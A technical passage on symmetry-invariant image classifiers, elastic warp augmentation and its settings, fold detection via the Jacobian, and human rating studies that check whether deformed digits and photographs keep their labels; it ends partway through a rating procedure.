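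With printed digits, nearly all the lost accuracy is on 6 and 9. The printed 2 and 5 do not match exactly when flipped, and neither loses accuracy. With handwriting, the loss is smaller but affects all three pairs: 2 and 5, 4 and 7, and 6 and 9. Accuracy drops most on 2, by 6.8 points, followed by 6, by 4.3. Each run has only about 100 test images of each digit, so the drops of about 1.4 points on 7 and 9 amount to one or two images per run. They are weaker evidence than the drops on 2 and 6.

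Weiler and Cesa also found that too much invariance can lower accuracy on digits, and that networks can avoid this by dropping part of the symmetry in their later layers.

### Why the printed result beats the ceiling

The invariant network scored 92.5 percent on printed digits, although the calculation above allows at most 90. The proof is sound, so the digits must violate one of the assumptions behind the 90 percent limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that a turned 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. Even a small difference, such as a straighter tail on the 9, puts the two digits in different orbits, because two images share an orbit only if turning or flipping one reproduces the other exactly. An invariant network can then give them different answers.

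For an orbit that contains one 6 and one 9, the dissent is the smaller of the two images' probabilities. The bound therefore measures how much the 6s in a collection overlap with its 9s after a half turn. It ranges from zero with no overlap to 10 percent with complete overlap.

The invariant network averaged 69.6 percent accuracy on the printed 6s and 9s, which gives a rough estimate of how much the two digits overlap. If the network was always right when the font distinguishes them and right half the time when it does not, about 39 percent of the 6s and 9s came from fonts that distinguish them. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since even the ordinary network made some mistakes on these digits.

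In handwriting, the overlap between half-turned 6s and real 9s, and the reverse, seems to be small. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that only look similar, and one of their experiments supports this view. They trained a network to tell unchanged MNIST images from images randomly turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A quarter of the "turned" images were still upright, so no network could be right more than 87.5 percent of the time. If half-turned 6s and 9s were indistinguishable from real 9s and 6s, the limit would be 85 percent. The network reached 86.9 percent, give or take 0.3, so it must have distinguished many of them.

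Calculating the bound requires knowing p(x), which Wang and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. Someone who does not know p(x) can use the same kind of test, training a network to tell original images from transformed ones. If the network scores close to the maximum, the transformed images hardly ever occur in the data and the symmetry is mostly extrinsic.

Lawrence and colleagues also trained a classifier on randomly rotated MNIST digits that kept their stored labels. It agreed with the stored labels on 97.6 percent of test images rotated in the same way. About 5 percent of those images were upside-down 6s and 9s. If the classifier had read them all as a person probably would, answering 9 for an upside-down 6, it could not have scored above 95 percent. It must therefore have given the stored label for more than half of them, recognising a 6 by details of handwriting even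 when the digit looked like a 9. These answers were scored as correct, although they resulted from excessive invariance.

Accuracy on upright images fell only slightly. This classifier again scored 97.6 percent, compared with 98.8 percent for one trained only on upright digits. A network made invariant by averaging its outputs over the four turns scored 98.0 percent.

### Symmetries that lead outside the data

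An extrinsic symmetry adds nothing to the bound, because the transformed images never occur and so no classifier can mislabel them. In practice, an extrinsic symmetry can raise or lower accuracy.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained networks to compare two pictures of three coloured ducks. The whole group turned by a multiple of 45 degrees between the pictures, and the network had to choose the angle from eight options. When the camera is directly overhead, turning both pictures by the same amount leaves the answer unchanged, so invariance to such turns is correct. When the camera is slanted, a turned picture no longer matches any view the camera could record, and the symmetry becomes extrinsic. An invariant network still outperformed an ordinary one of similar size under every distortion that made the symmetry extrinsic, especially with little training data. A likely reason is that a turned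 picture, though impossible as a photograph, is still close to a real view of turned ducks.

In one variant of the task, the experimenters reversed the sign of the right answer whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. This made the symmetry incorrect, because turning the pictures can change which duck is on the left and therefore change the right answer. Reversing the sign makes no difference for angles of 0 and 180 degrees, which are a quarter of the cases. For the other three quarters, an invariant network can be right at most half the time. This limits its accuracy to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5 percent. Its measured accuracy matched this limit, and the ordinary network did better.

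The 2023 paper gives a counterexample in which an extrinsic symmetry makes an easy task impossible for a simple classifier. Take four points in space, for instance:

| Point | Label |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | + |
| (1, 1, 1) | + |
| (0, 1, −1) | − |
| (1, 0, −1) | − |

The third coordinate alone gives the label, so a flat plane separates the classes. Flipping the sign of that coordinate is an extrinsic symmetry, because the mirror image of each point, such as (0, 0, −1), is not in the data. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, adds a constant, and chooses a class by the sign of the total. If it is required to ignore the flip, it must give the third coordinate zero weight, so it can use only the first two.

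On those two coordinates, the label is + when they are equal and − when they differ, a pattern called exclusive-or. No linear classifier can reproduce it. The two + points add up to (1, 1), and so do the two − points, so any linear score has the same total over both pairs and cannot be positive on both + points and negative on both − points. The best linear classifier gets three of the four points right.

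A more flexible network could learn the exclusive-or pattern, so the task here is harder but the errors are avoidable. The harm can still be large in practice. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, using a network that treated mirrored scenes as equivalent. The two sides of the workspace differed only in their shades of grey, with five shades used only on the left and five others only on the right. These shades were enough for the network to succeed every time, but it succeeded in only 71.5 percent of trials. An ordinary network, which could distinguish left from right directly, succeeded in 99.5 percent.

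Some of the loss on handwritten digits might disappear with more training data. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on 2 and 5 to incorrect equivariance, but by their definition equivariance is incorrect here only if a flipped 2 exactly matches a real 5, which must be rare in handwriting. More often the two are just similar, and an invariant network has to separate them by finer details than an ordinary network needs. More data might help it learn those details, but could not help it separate identical images.

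Ignoring a symmetry can lower accuracy even when the symmetry preserves every label. Lawrence and colleagues tested networks on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional models of everyday objects in 40 classes. A chair is still a chair at any angle, but the collection stores its objects in standard positions, which give some information about the class. On the original objects, a network trained without rotations scored 78.1 percent, while one built to ignore rotation scored 60.1 percent. The small molecules in their study were also stored in standard positions, but ignoring rotation helped or did little harm for nearly all the properties tested, because a molecule's position gave little information about them.

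### Confidence as well as accuracy

Classifiers usually report a confidence with each answer. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the images on which it reports 80 percent confidence, it is right on 80 percent. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, extended the theory to this property. They use the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ r(p) · |A(p) − p|,

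where r(p) is the share of images on which the classifier reports confidence p, and A(p) is its accuracy on those images. An invariant classifier gives every image in an orbit the same confidence as well as the same answer, so the bound on accuracy applies separately at each level of confidence.

In the idealised font, where 6s and 9s match exactly when rotated, an invariant classifier is right about them half the time. If it reports 99 percent confidence on these digits, they add 0.2 × 0.49, or nearly 0.10, to the calibration error. If it reports 50 percent, they add nothing, and a person could check the low-confidence digits. An incorrect symmetry therefore makes errors unavoidable but does not by itself make the classifier overconfident.

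Berman and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the calibration error, but these are often loose. With two classes, the upper limit is 1 − m, where m is the smallest unavoidable error at any level of confidence. In one of their examples, the upper limit is 0.9. The limit also falls as the unavoidable error rises, so it cannot show that a worse symmetry leads to worse calibration, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

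In one experiment, researchers arranged points in spirals at two heights and trained a network that could not distinguish the heights. When the symmetry was incorrect for most of the data, the network's accuracy was below about 70 percent and its calibration error reached about 25 percent. Both improved as the symmetry became correct for more of the data, while an ordinary network's results hardly changed. The researchers designed the data set to produce this effect, so the experiment shows that the harm is possible but not how common it is.

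They also tested networks on photographs of galaxies, which have no right way up. Accuracy generally rose as they made the networks invariant to more angles of rotation, but calibration error went up and down without a clear trend.

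## Making elastic warps and limiting their strength

An elastic warp shifts each pixel by its own horizontal and vertical offset. There are far too many offsets to choose by hand, so programs usually generate them at random and then smooth them. Depending on a few settings that control the randomness and smoothing, a warped 7 can look as if another person wrote it or break up into scattered dots.

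### Random arrows, smoothed

The standard recipe comes from Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, who wanted more training examples for networks that read handwriting. They reasoned that a writer's hand muscles oscillate in an uncontrolled way, dampened by inertia, which produces variations that affine maps cannot imitate. Their program works in four steps:

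1. For every pixel, draw two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for the horizontal part of its arrow and one for the vertical part.
2. Replace each number with a weighted average of the numbers around it. The weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve of width σ, measured in pixels.
3. Multiply all the averages by a factor α.
4. Resample the image along the arrows with bilinear interpolation, treating everything outside the frame as background.

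Neither σ nor α directly gives the distance that the content moves, but a short calculation does. A random number between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.577. Smoothing with width σ has the effect of averaging over 4πσ² pixels, and this divides the standard deviation by the square root of that number. The typical displacement along each axis is therefore

α × 0.577 / √(4πσ²) ≈ 0.163 × α/σ.

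On MNIST digits enlarged to 29 pixels a side, Simard and colleagues got their best results with a smoothing width of σ = 4 and a strength of α = 34, which give a typical displacement of about 1.4 pixels along each axis.

When σ is close to zero, there is no averaging, so neighbouring pixels take their values from unrelated places and the digit turns into noise. When σ is very large, all the averages are close to zero and the image hardly changes. Simard and colleagues also describe rescaling the smoothed field to a fixed overall length before multiplying by α. With rescaling, a large σ gives a nearly affine map, and a very large one gives a plain shift in a random direction. It is unclear from their text whether they rescaled the fields in their experiments. Rescaling makes little difference at their preferred settings, where the typical displacement is 1.2 pixels with it and 1.4 without.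 At σ = 8, the typical displacement is 1.2 pixels with rescaling and 0.7 without.

Realistic handwriting lies between the extremes, but the inventors were inconsistent about where. Their illustration presents σ = 8 as matching the properties of the hand and σ = 4 as too variable, yet σ = 4 worked best in training. They don't give the α used in the illustration, which may explain the difference.

The warps made the networks more accurate. A two-layer network misread 1.6 percent of the MNIST test digits after training without distortions, 1.1 percent after training with affine distortions and 0.7 percent after training with elastic ones. A convolutional network misread 0.6 percent with affine distortions and 0.4 percent with elastic ones, the best MNIST result the researchers knew of. Every warped digit kept its stored label, so the improvement suggests that most of those labels were still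 right. A small share could still have been wrong, which a network can often tolerate in training but which would distort a test.

### The elastic transform in ImageNet-C

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set of ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. One is an elastic transform, which they describe as stretching or contracting small image regions.

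The program also does something else. In the version in YAMLE, a software library that adapts the code to images of any size, it starts with a random affine map. It takes three corners of a central square, about two thirds as wide as the image, and moves each by a random amount. Only then does it apply a warp of the kind that Simard and colleagues devised, without rescaling. For a photograph 224 pixels a side, the settings work out as follows, with the last column calculated from α and σ:

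| Severity | Largest corner movement per axis (pixels) | α | σ | Typical elastic displacement per axis (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 448 | 157 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 45 | 448 | 18 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 11 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 16 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 27 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

At level 1 the smoothing is so wide that the elastic part is almost a shift of about a pixel, and nearly all the visible change is affine. Level 2 moves the content furthest, and its affine part can tilt one side of the central square by up to 57 degrees. Levels 3 to 5 crumple the picture on a fine scale. The five levels are therefore different kinds of warp rather than one warp at increasing strength. ImageNet-C combines a classifier's errors at all five into one score, which mixes tolerance of tilting with tolerance of crumpling.

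For images between 32 and 64 pixels wide, YAMLE uses different settings, and level 1 has no elastic part. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the benchmark paper, reports that corruption results on 32-pixel images do not predict results on larger ones.

### Coarse grids and optimised fields

A program can also draw random arrows at a few widely spaced control points and interpolate between them, instead of smoothing one arrow per pixel. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) uses a 3 by 3 grid of random arrows to train a network that outlines cells in microscope images. *3D U-Net* (2016), which handles image volumes, places the control points 32 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) apart, draws arrows with a standard deviation of 4, and interpolates between them with smooth curves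 called B-splines.

The grid spacing controls how smooth the warp is, as σ does in the smoothing recipe, because a few distant control points cannot produce fine crumpling. The strength is easier to state than in that recipe because the program samples the displacements directly. TorchIO's *RandomElasticDeformation*, a tool for medical images, lets the user set the largest displacement of a control point along each axis. Its documentation warns that the image may fold over itself if this maximum exceeds half the grid spacing. With control points 7 pixels apart on an MNIST digit, the warning would apply above 3.5 pixels.

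A program can also optimise the arrows. Registration software adjusts them until one medical scan lines up with another, and an adversarial search adjusts them until a classifier makes a mistake. Optimising doesn't guarantee a smooth warp, so the program has to penalise or smooth away differences between neighbouring arrows.

### One name for different operations

"Elastic deformation" can refer to any of these methods, and the names of the settings are inconsistent too. Simard and colleagues use σ for the smoothing width, but *Analysis of the performance of U-Net neural networks for the segmentation of living cells* (2022) uses it for the size of the displacements. In brainrise (2023), a package for brain images, alpha controls smoothness. In Keras' *RandomElasticTransform layer*, "scale" sets the strength of the warp and "factor" sets the probability of applying it. PyTorch Connectomics'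 documentation describes alpha as the maximum distance a pixel moves. This is a valid upper limit, because averages of numbers between −1 and 1 stay in that range, but it is far above the usual movement when an alpha of 34 typically moves pixels by 1.4.

Default settings for elastic warps differ between libraries. *icevision_ElasticTransform* cites Simard and colleagues "with modifications" and defaults to α = 1 and σ = 50, plus an affine setting of 50. If those numbers are in pixels, as in ImageNet-C, the elastic part has no visible effect, and all the visible warping is affine. Kornia, a computer-vision library, cites the same recipe and defaults to α = 1 and σ = 32, while PyTorch's *ElasticTransform* defaults to α = 50 and σ = 5.

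Gulshad, Sosnovik and Smeulders (2021), in *Built-in Elastic Transformations for Improved Robustness*, call a transformation elastic if its displacement field is smooth. The ones they built into their network combine rotation and scaling. For their test images, they chose strengths that lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 5 and 10 percentage points. This makes the test suitably hard for the network but provides no evidence that people would still give the images their original labels.

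A test report should therefore give the displacements that the program actually produced, in pixels, along with the names and values of its settings.

### When a warp folds the image

A warp folds an image when neighbouring pixels fetch their content in reversed order. Part of the picture then appears mirrored, and some of the old content appears more than once. The test for folding uses the Jacobian determinant, which compares areas before and after the warp. If the arrow at (x, y) has a horizontal part v₁ and a vertical part v₂, the determinant is

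J = (1 + ∂v₁/∂x)(1 + ∂v₂/∂y) − (∂v₁/∂y)(∂v₂/∂x).

Here ∂v₁/∂x is the rate at which v₁ changes from left to right, and the other terms are defined similarly. A small patch of the new image takes its content from a patch of the old one with |J| times the area, so the content looks enlarged where J is between 0 and 1 and shrunk where J is above 1. A negative J means the patch is mirrored. For an affine map, J is ae − bd, which is −1 for a flip. A fold is therefore a flip confined to part of the image.

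On a pixel grid, the program has to estimate the rates of change from differences between pixels, and the choice of difference matters. Zhao, Zhou and Liao (2026), in *Certified folding-free deformable image registration*, give an example in which all the arrows are zero except one, which is 1.5 pixels long. Suppose that it sits in column 5 and points right. The row containing it then looks like this:

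| New column | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetches from column | 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Step to the next column's source | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the step between the two neighbours' sources | 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Column 5 samples a point to the right of the one column 6 samples, so their order is reversed and the image folds. Because there are no vertical displacements, J equals the horizontal step. The one-sided step from column 5 to column 6 gives J = −0.5, and the negative value shows the fold. The bottom row uses central differences, a common way to calculate J, and all its values are positive. The fold doesn't show up there because the central difference at column 5 uses only columns 4 and 6, so it doesn't depend on how far column 5 itself has moved.

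*On Finite Difference Jacobian Computation in Deformable Image Registration* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a reliable test for folds in two-dimensional images. The test calculates J four times at each pixel, pairing the step to the left or right neighbour with the step to the one above or below. Each result is twice the signed area of a triangle after the warp, and a negative area means that the triangle has turned over. If all four are positive at every pixel, the warp has no folds. The central-difference value is the average of the four, so it can be positive even when one triangle has turned over. Zhao and colleagues tested maps from ANTs SyN, a widely used registration program, and found folded or collapsed cells in every one, with a median of ten cells that the usual check had missed.

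Multiplying all the arrows by a small enough positive factor t removes any fold, because J is 1 everywhere when the arrows have zero length. In the example, the step from column 5 to column 6 becomes 1 − 1.5t, so the fold disappears when t is below two thirds.

For the smoothing recipe, it is possible to estimate how often folds occur. The four rates of change in J behave like independent, normally distributed numbers with variance s² = α²/(24πσ⁴). The share of the image where J is negative is then ½·exp(−1/(2s²)), or

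½·exp(−12πσ⁴/α²).

At σ = 4 and α = 34 this share is about 0.01 percent, or a tenth of a pixel per digit, so most warped digits have no fold. Because the formula uses the fourth power of σ, lowering σ to 3 with the same α raises the share to 3.6 percent. The same formula gives about 1 percent for level 4 of the ImageNet-C transform on a 224-pixel photograph and 13 percent for level 5. A photograph of a cat can contain many such folds, each only a few pixels across, and still show a cat, but in a small digit a fold can duplicate or cut a stroke.

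A warp without folds can be undone, at least before interpolation. Reversing the arrows only approximately undoes it, because the reversed arrows start from the wrong places. PyTorch uses this shortcut and warns of large errors when displacements are large. Warping an image and then reversing the arrows is therefore a less exact control for blur than turning it by 20 degrees and back.

### What a warp can do to a digit's label

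If J is positive everywhere and the arrows are zero along the border, the warp is a continuous one-to-one map of the frame onto itself with a continuous inverse, as Zhao and colleagues prove. Such a map can stretch and bend a stroke but cannot cut it or join it to another one. It also preserves the number of holes, meaning blank areas completely surrounded by ink:

| Holes | Digits as usually written |
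|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and an open 4 |
| 1 | 0, 6, 9 and a closed 4 |
| 2 | 8 |

A warp of this kind cannot turn a 3 into an 8, because it would have to create two holes, or an 8 into a 0, because it would have to remove one. The number of holes depends on how the digit is written, so a 2 with a loop at its foot has one hole, and a hastily written 6 may have none.

Digits with the same number of holes have no such protection. Pulling the top of a 1 sideways gives a 7. A warp can turn a 2 into a 5 by straightening its stroke and bending it the other way. No rotation can do this, because 2 and 5 have opposite handedness, but a warp can bend the shape as well as move it. A warp can also turn a 6 into a 9 by rotating the middle of the picture 180 degrees while the border stays still.

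Turning a 1 with a small flag at the top into a 7 may require moving strokes only a few pixels, while turning a 2 into a 5 means moving strokes across much of the digit's width. At a typical displacement of 1.4 pixels, wrong labels are therefore more likely to come from 1s and 7s than from 2s and 5s.

At 28 by 28 pixels, even the argument from holes has exceptions, because it applies to the continuous map and the program only samples that map at pixel positions. Suppose a blank gap one pixel wide separates two strokes, so that a row reads 1, 0, 1. If the warp moves this part by half a pixel, the values between the strokes become 0.5 and 0.5. The gap is now grey, so a 3 whose ends nearly touch its middle may look like an 8. Where the warp shrinks the picture, the program may fill neighbouring pixels from points three or four pixels apart and skip a narrow gap. A thin stroke can disappear in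 the same way, which would open the loop of a 6. A hole can also leave the frame if the arrows at the border are not zero.

Checking J therefore rules out many label changes but not all, so an elastic warp also needs a limit on its strength. Because shortening the arrows brings any warped digit back towards the original, a low enough limit always preserves its label. Flips have no strength to limit, so a tester has to decide for each class whether to use them.

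### Ways to state the limit

Limits on the largest displacement, the average displacement and the roughness of the field can rank the same deformations differently. In the table, roughness is the average length of the difference between neighbouring arrows, and all three deformations apply to a 28-pixel image:

| Deformation | Largest displacement (pixels) | Average displacement (pixels) | Roughness | Folds? |
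|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 3 pixels | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | no |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.17 | no |
| One arrow of 1.5 pixels, all others zero | 1.5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | yes |

Only one of the deformations folds the image, yet it has the smallest maximum and average displacements, and its roughness is far lower than that of the harmless rotation.

A limit on the largest displacement is easy to understand and holds for every pixel. However, it does not distinguish a shift that moves the whole digit by 3 pixels from a warp that moves one stroke 3 pixels towards another, although only the warp can close a gap. Subtracting the average displacement first removes the shift from the measurement. The limit also needs to be set relative to image width, because 3 pixels are 11 percent of the width of an MNIST image but just over 1 percent of the width of a 224-pixel photograph.

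The average displacement can be small even when a warp severely damages part of an image. Moving a 5×5-pixel patch by 6 pixels is enough to displace part of a stroke, but adds only 0.19 pixels to the average over an MNIST image. The average also includes arrows in the blank background, where they have no visible effect.

Shifts don't affect roughness and uneven bending increases it, but a broad, gentle warp can move a stroke far without being rough. Level 2 of the ImageNet-C transform has larger elastic displacements than level 5 and almost no folds. Liu and colleagues note that medical imaging researchers often measure irregularity by the standard deviation of log J. This is zero for every rotation because J is 1 everywhere, so a half turn that changes a 6 into a 9 would count as perfectly regular.

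A more informative limit uses both the largest displacement, after subtracting the average arrow, and the smallest one-sided value of J. The program should check both on every field it draws, because σ and α fix only the typical strength and an unlucky draw can be much stronger. If a field fails either check, the program can shorten the arrows or draw again. Human readers still have to determine the displacement limit, because the distance at which a 1 starts to look like a 7 depends on how someone wrote the 1.

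## Checking with human readers that the label survived

A rule of thumb is the weakest evidence that a deformed image has kept its label. Having the tester look at the images is somewhat better. The strongest evidence comes from a blinded study, in which several people who do not know the original label say what they see or answer that they cannot tell.

### Rules of thumb and the tester's own eye

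A rule of thumb is a limit taken from elsewhere, such as 30 degrees because earlier papers used it. Using one takes no work, but it doesn't account for the classes in the task. A rotation that is harmless for a cat may be too much for a 1 that already looks a bit like a 7.

A more cautious rule would allow only changes that people cannot see. According to *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024), people start to notice a rotation of a natural image at about 3.6 degrees, give or take 1.5. Such a limit would preserve nearly every label, but it would also rule out most of the deformations worth testing, because people notice a tilt long before they would call the object something else.

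Mu and Gilmer checked MNIST-C by looking at the images. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used a similar criterion for ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of photographs that a program alters to make a classifier fail. They strengthened each alteration until it either cut a specially trained network's accuracy below 25 percent or produced images that "confuse humans". The problem with judging by eye is that the tester knows the original label, and someone who knows that a shape started as a 7 will easily keep seeing a 7. Inspection also leaves no count of doubtful images for others to check.

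Software can do some of this checking, but it may measure the wrong thing. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to score how realistic altered images looked. An image can look realistic even when its label has changed, since a 6 rotated 180 degrees can look like a realistic 9. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) used an automatic detector to check whether generated images still contained the right object. The detector's results matched people's judgements on 521 of 699 images. It rejected 99 images that contained the object and passed 79 that did not.

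Human studies can also reveal the label to raters, for example by showing them the original digit next to the deformed copy. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026), three annotators per item compared two versions of a captioned image, and a majority accepted both in 467 of 480 cases. That design suits checking whether a caption still fits, but not whether people can still recognize a deformed digit without seeing the original.

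### The human study behind ImageNet-UA

The current version of the ImageNet-UA paper (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023), which has the same title, reports a study with paid raters. Four people labelled each photograph by choosing from a list of classes or marking the image as too corrupted, and the majority answer counted. The classes came from a subset of ImageNet, whose size the paper gives as both 100 and 200. The last column below is the remainder after subtracting the other two, so it consists of wrong answers and possibly tied votes.

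| Photographs | Correct (%) | Corrupted or ambiguous (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Elastic warp | 92.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Glitch (shifted colour bars) | 80.2 | 16.0 | 3.8 |
| Average of all eight alterations | 91.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

People failed to label 8 percent of the warped images correctly, but they also failed on 4.6 percent of the unaltered photographs, so the warp accounts for a loss of about 3.4 points. An ordinary network labels only 4.4 percent of photographs correctly under the same attack, so nearly all of its errors are real ones. The raters checked only the middle of the benchmark's three warp strengths, so this holds for that strength.

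The "corrupted" column is harder to interpret, because raters used that answer more often for untouched photographs than for warped ones. Kaufmann and colleagues had told them that one of the listed labels was present and asked them to avoid "corrupted" unless necessary. A rater who cannot recognise a warped animal will pick the most likely name by elimination, and some of those picks will be correct. The larger remainder for warped images, 6.0 percent against 0.4 percent for untouched ones, may reflect such guesses.

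If a warp makes one breed of dog look like a breed that isn't on the multiple-choice list, raters can't report it. A majority vote also counts an image that three of four raters agree on the same as one that all four agree on.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether every image was somewhat hard or some were easy and others impossible. In *Semantic Apertures* (2026), people chose among ten options to name the target in 500 images that also contained competing content, and they were right 69.8 percent of the time. Of these images, 188 received only correct answers, 31 received no correct answers, and the other 281 received some of each.

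The answer options can reveal such doubt. The Goldilocks study offered the true class, the model's answer, "both" and "neither", which separates an image that fits two classes from one that fits none. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) scores label preservation, realism, ambiguity and agreement between raters separately.

### How searching for errors turns up changed labels

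Software engineers have also studied whether labels survive test generators, programs that alter images until a classifier's answer changes. Riccio and Tonella (2022) ran five of them for *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* and had 220 people judge the results, with two people rating each image. For digits, raters chose one of the ten classes or, depending on the dataset, "not a handwritten digit" or "not a house number". An image was *valid* if both raters placed it in some class, and its label was *preserved* if that class was the original one. An invalid image is thus label-destroying, and a valid image with a new class is label-changing.

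On MNIST, 96 percent of the images were valid on average, but the share of valid images that kept their label ranged from 54 to 99 percent, depending on the generator. On photographs of house numbers, only 38 percent of valid images kept their label. DeepJanus, the generator closest to an elastic warp, moves the control points of a digit's outline. All its MNIST images were valid, and 93 percent of them kept their label. On house numbers, 61 percent of its images were valid, and 9 percent of those kept their label.

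Every digit test started from a 5, so these numbers don't cover 1s and 7s. Riccio and Tonella also discarded images on which the two raters disagreed, about a quarter to a third of the house numbers. Those are probably the most doubtful images, so the rates for the full set could be worse.

Two automatic validators matched the human verdicts in 78 percent of cases. They check whether an image resembles the training data, so a 5 that has become a clean 6 passes easily.

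In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with newer image generators and 364 raters. With large alterations to MNIST digits, the three generators produced 99, 96 and 87 apparent errors. Raters confirmed that the image was valid and kept its label in only 36, 42 and 12 of these, respectively.

Such rates are low partly because the generators keep only images that changed the classifier's answer, and the answer may have changed because the image's true class did. The same selection occurs in an ordinary robustness test when someone looks at the errors. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 warped digits have changed class, and that a classifier classifies all 20 correctly but misclassifies 30 of the other 980. The stored labels are right for 98 percent of the images, yet 20 of the 50 apparent errors are correct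 answers. It therefore helps to have people read every apparent error as well as a random sample, and this adds little work. The random sample is still needed because the apparent errors don't include cases of excessive invariance, which the stored labels count as correct.

### Limits set by human performance

A tester can derive a limit from people's answers instead of checking one that someone has already chosen. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) did this in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* with about 2,000 participants, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car. They tested each of eight alterations with 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

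Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by visual change, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used a one-sided binomial test to find where accuracy dropped significantly below accuracy on the originals. For artificial frost, that point was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, so a limit from one collection does not carry over to another. None of the 13 classifiers they tested met the resulting requirements with 95 percent confidence. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 14 corruptions and found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had suggested.

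A tester has to change several parts of this method to use it for deformations. The eight original alterations affect properties such as colour, sharpness and noise, and the scale of visual change is designed for those effects, so the tester has to use the angle or the displacement in pixels instead. The short viewing time makes the comparison between people and machines fair, but a check on labels should give readers as long as they want. The question "car or not?" is also easy to answer correctly by guessing. If a third of viewers saw nothing and guessed, and the rest answered correctly, about 83 percent of the answers would still be right.

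The significance test tends to give a more permissive limit when the study is small, because with fewer answers only a larger drop is significant. A safer rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to stay above a chosen level, which makes the limit stricter when the study is small.

### How people read turned and mirrored characters

In *Decisions about identity and orientation of rotated letters and digits*, Corballis, Zbrodoff and colleagues (1978) timed people's decisions about single characters, some of them backward, and found that the angle had little effect on how long identification took. Koriat and Norman (1989) add that a slight effect on naming time faded with practice, but that turning whole words or sentences greatly impairs reading. Koriat, Norman and Kimchi (1991) list several other experiments in which the angle hardly mattered for single characters. These experiments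 measured speed, not whether readers agreed with each other. Still, if people name an upside-down 4 almost as fast as an upright one, it has probably kept its label.

Corballis and colleagues found that people identified mirrored characters more slowly than normal ones at every angle. The angle does matter when people have to decide whether a character is mirrored rather than name it. *Visual expertise for aerial- and ground-views of houses* reports that, in an experiment with mirror-reversed letters, people made more errors and responded more slowly as the difference in orientation between two letters grew. A letter and its mirror image have the same strokes and corners, so these features are not enough to tell them apart. People seem to turn the character upright in their minds before deciding. Quan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Mirror-normal difference in the late phase of mental rotation*,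 conclude that people probably then turn a mirrored letter out of the plane as well, like flipping over a card.

People can apparently recognise a character before they work out which way it faces, as Corballis suggests for objects in general in *Pigs in space*. A hurried rater may therefore call a backward 3 a 3 without noticing that it is backward. In a study of flips, it helps to ask raters separately which digit the image shows and whether it is written correctly. The choice of raters also matters, because people who cannot read, and readers of some scripts without mirrored letters, such as Tamil, are poor at telling mirror images apart, according to *The inhibition of mirror generalization of letters in school-aged children*.

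### When a 6 is neither a 6 nor a 9

If a 6 and a 9 have the same shape, a reader cannot tell which one they are looking at without first knowing its orientation. A 6 turned by θ degrees is θ degrees from an upright 6 and 180 − θ degrees from an upright 9, so at 90 degrees it is equally far from both.

Koriat and Norman (1985) describe a proposal that a slightly tilted character still looks upright as long as its top and bottom match those in memory, and that the range of such angles differs between letters. If this also holds for digits, readers will call a turned 6 a 6 up to some angle, call it a 9 beyond some larger angle, and be unsure in between. The experiments do not give these two angles for handwriting, and the angles must vary from image to image. A 6 with a strongly curved back, unlike the straight-stemmed 9s shown with it, may still be read as a 6 at larger angles.

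In the band where a digit could be read as a 6 or a 9, adding raters does not settle which label is right. A hundred people may split 50 to 50, and that split is then the correct description of the image, so it would be arbitrary to mark a classifier wrong for answering 9.

The other images in a batch also influence raters' answers. If every image has the same tilt, raters can infer it from the 4s and 7s and allow for it when they reach a 6. A study should therefore mix the angles and ask people to name each image as it appears on the screen, without guessing how it looked before.

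### A procedure for finding the limit

1. Draw images at random for each class and each strength of deformation, and include undeformed ones.
2. Show each image alone, in random order and without its stored label. Never show a rater two versions of the same image.
3. Offer every class of the task, plus "more than one of these" and "none of these or cannot tell". Set no time limit.
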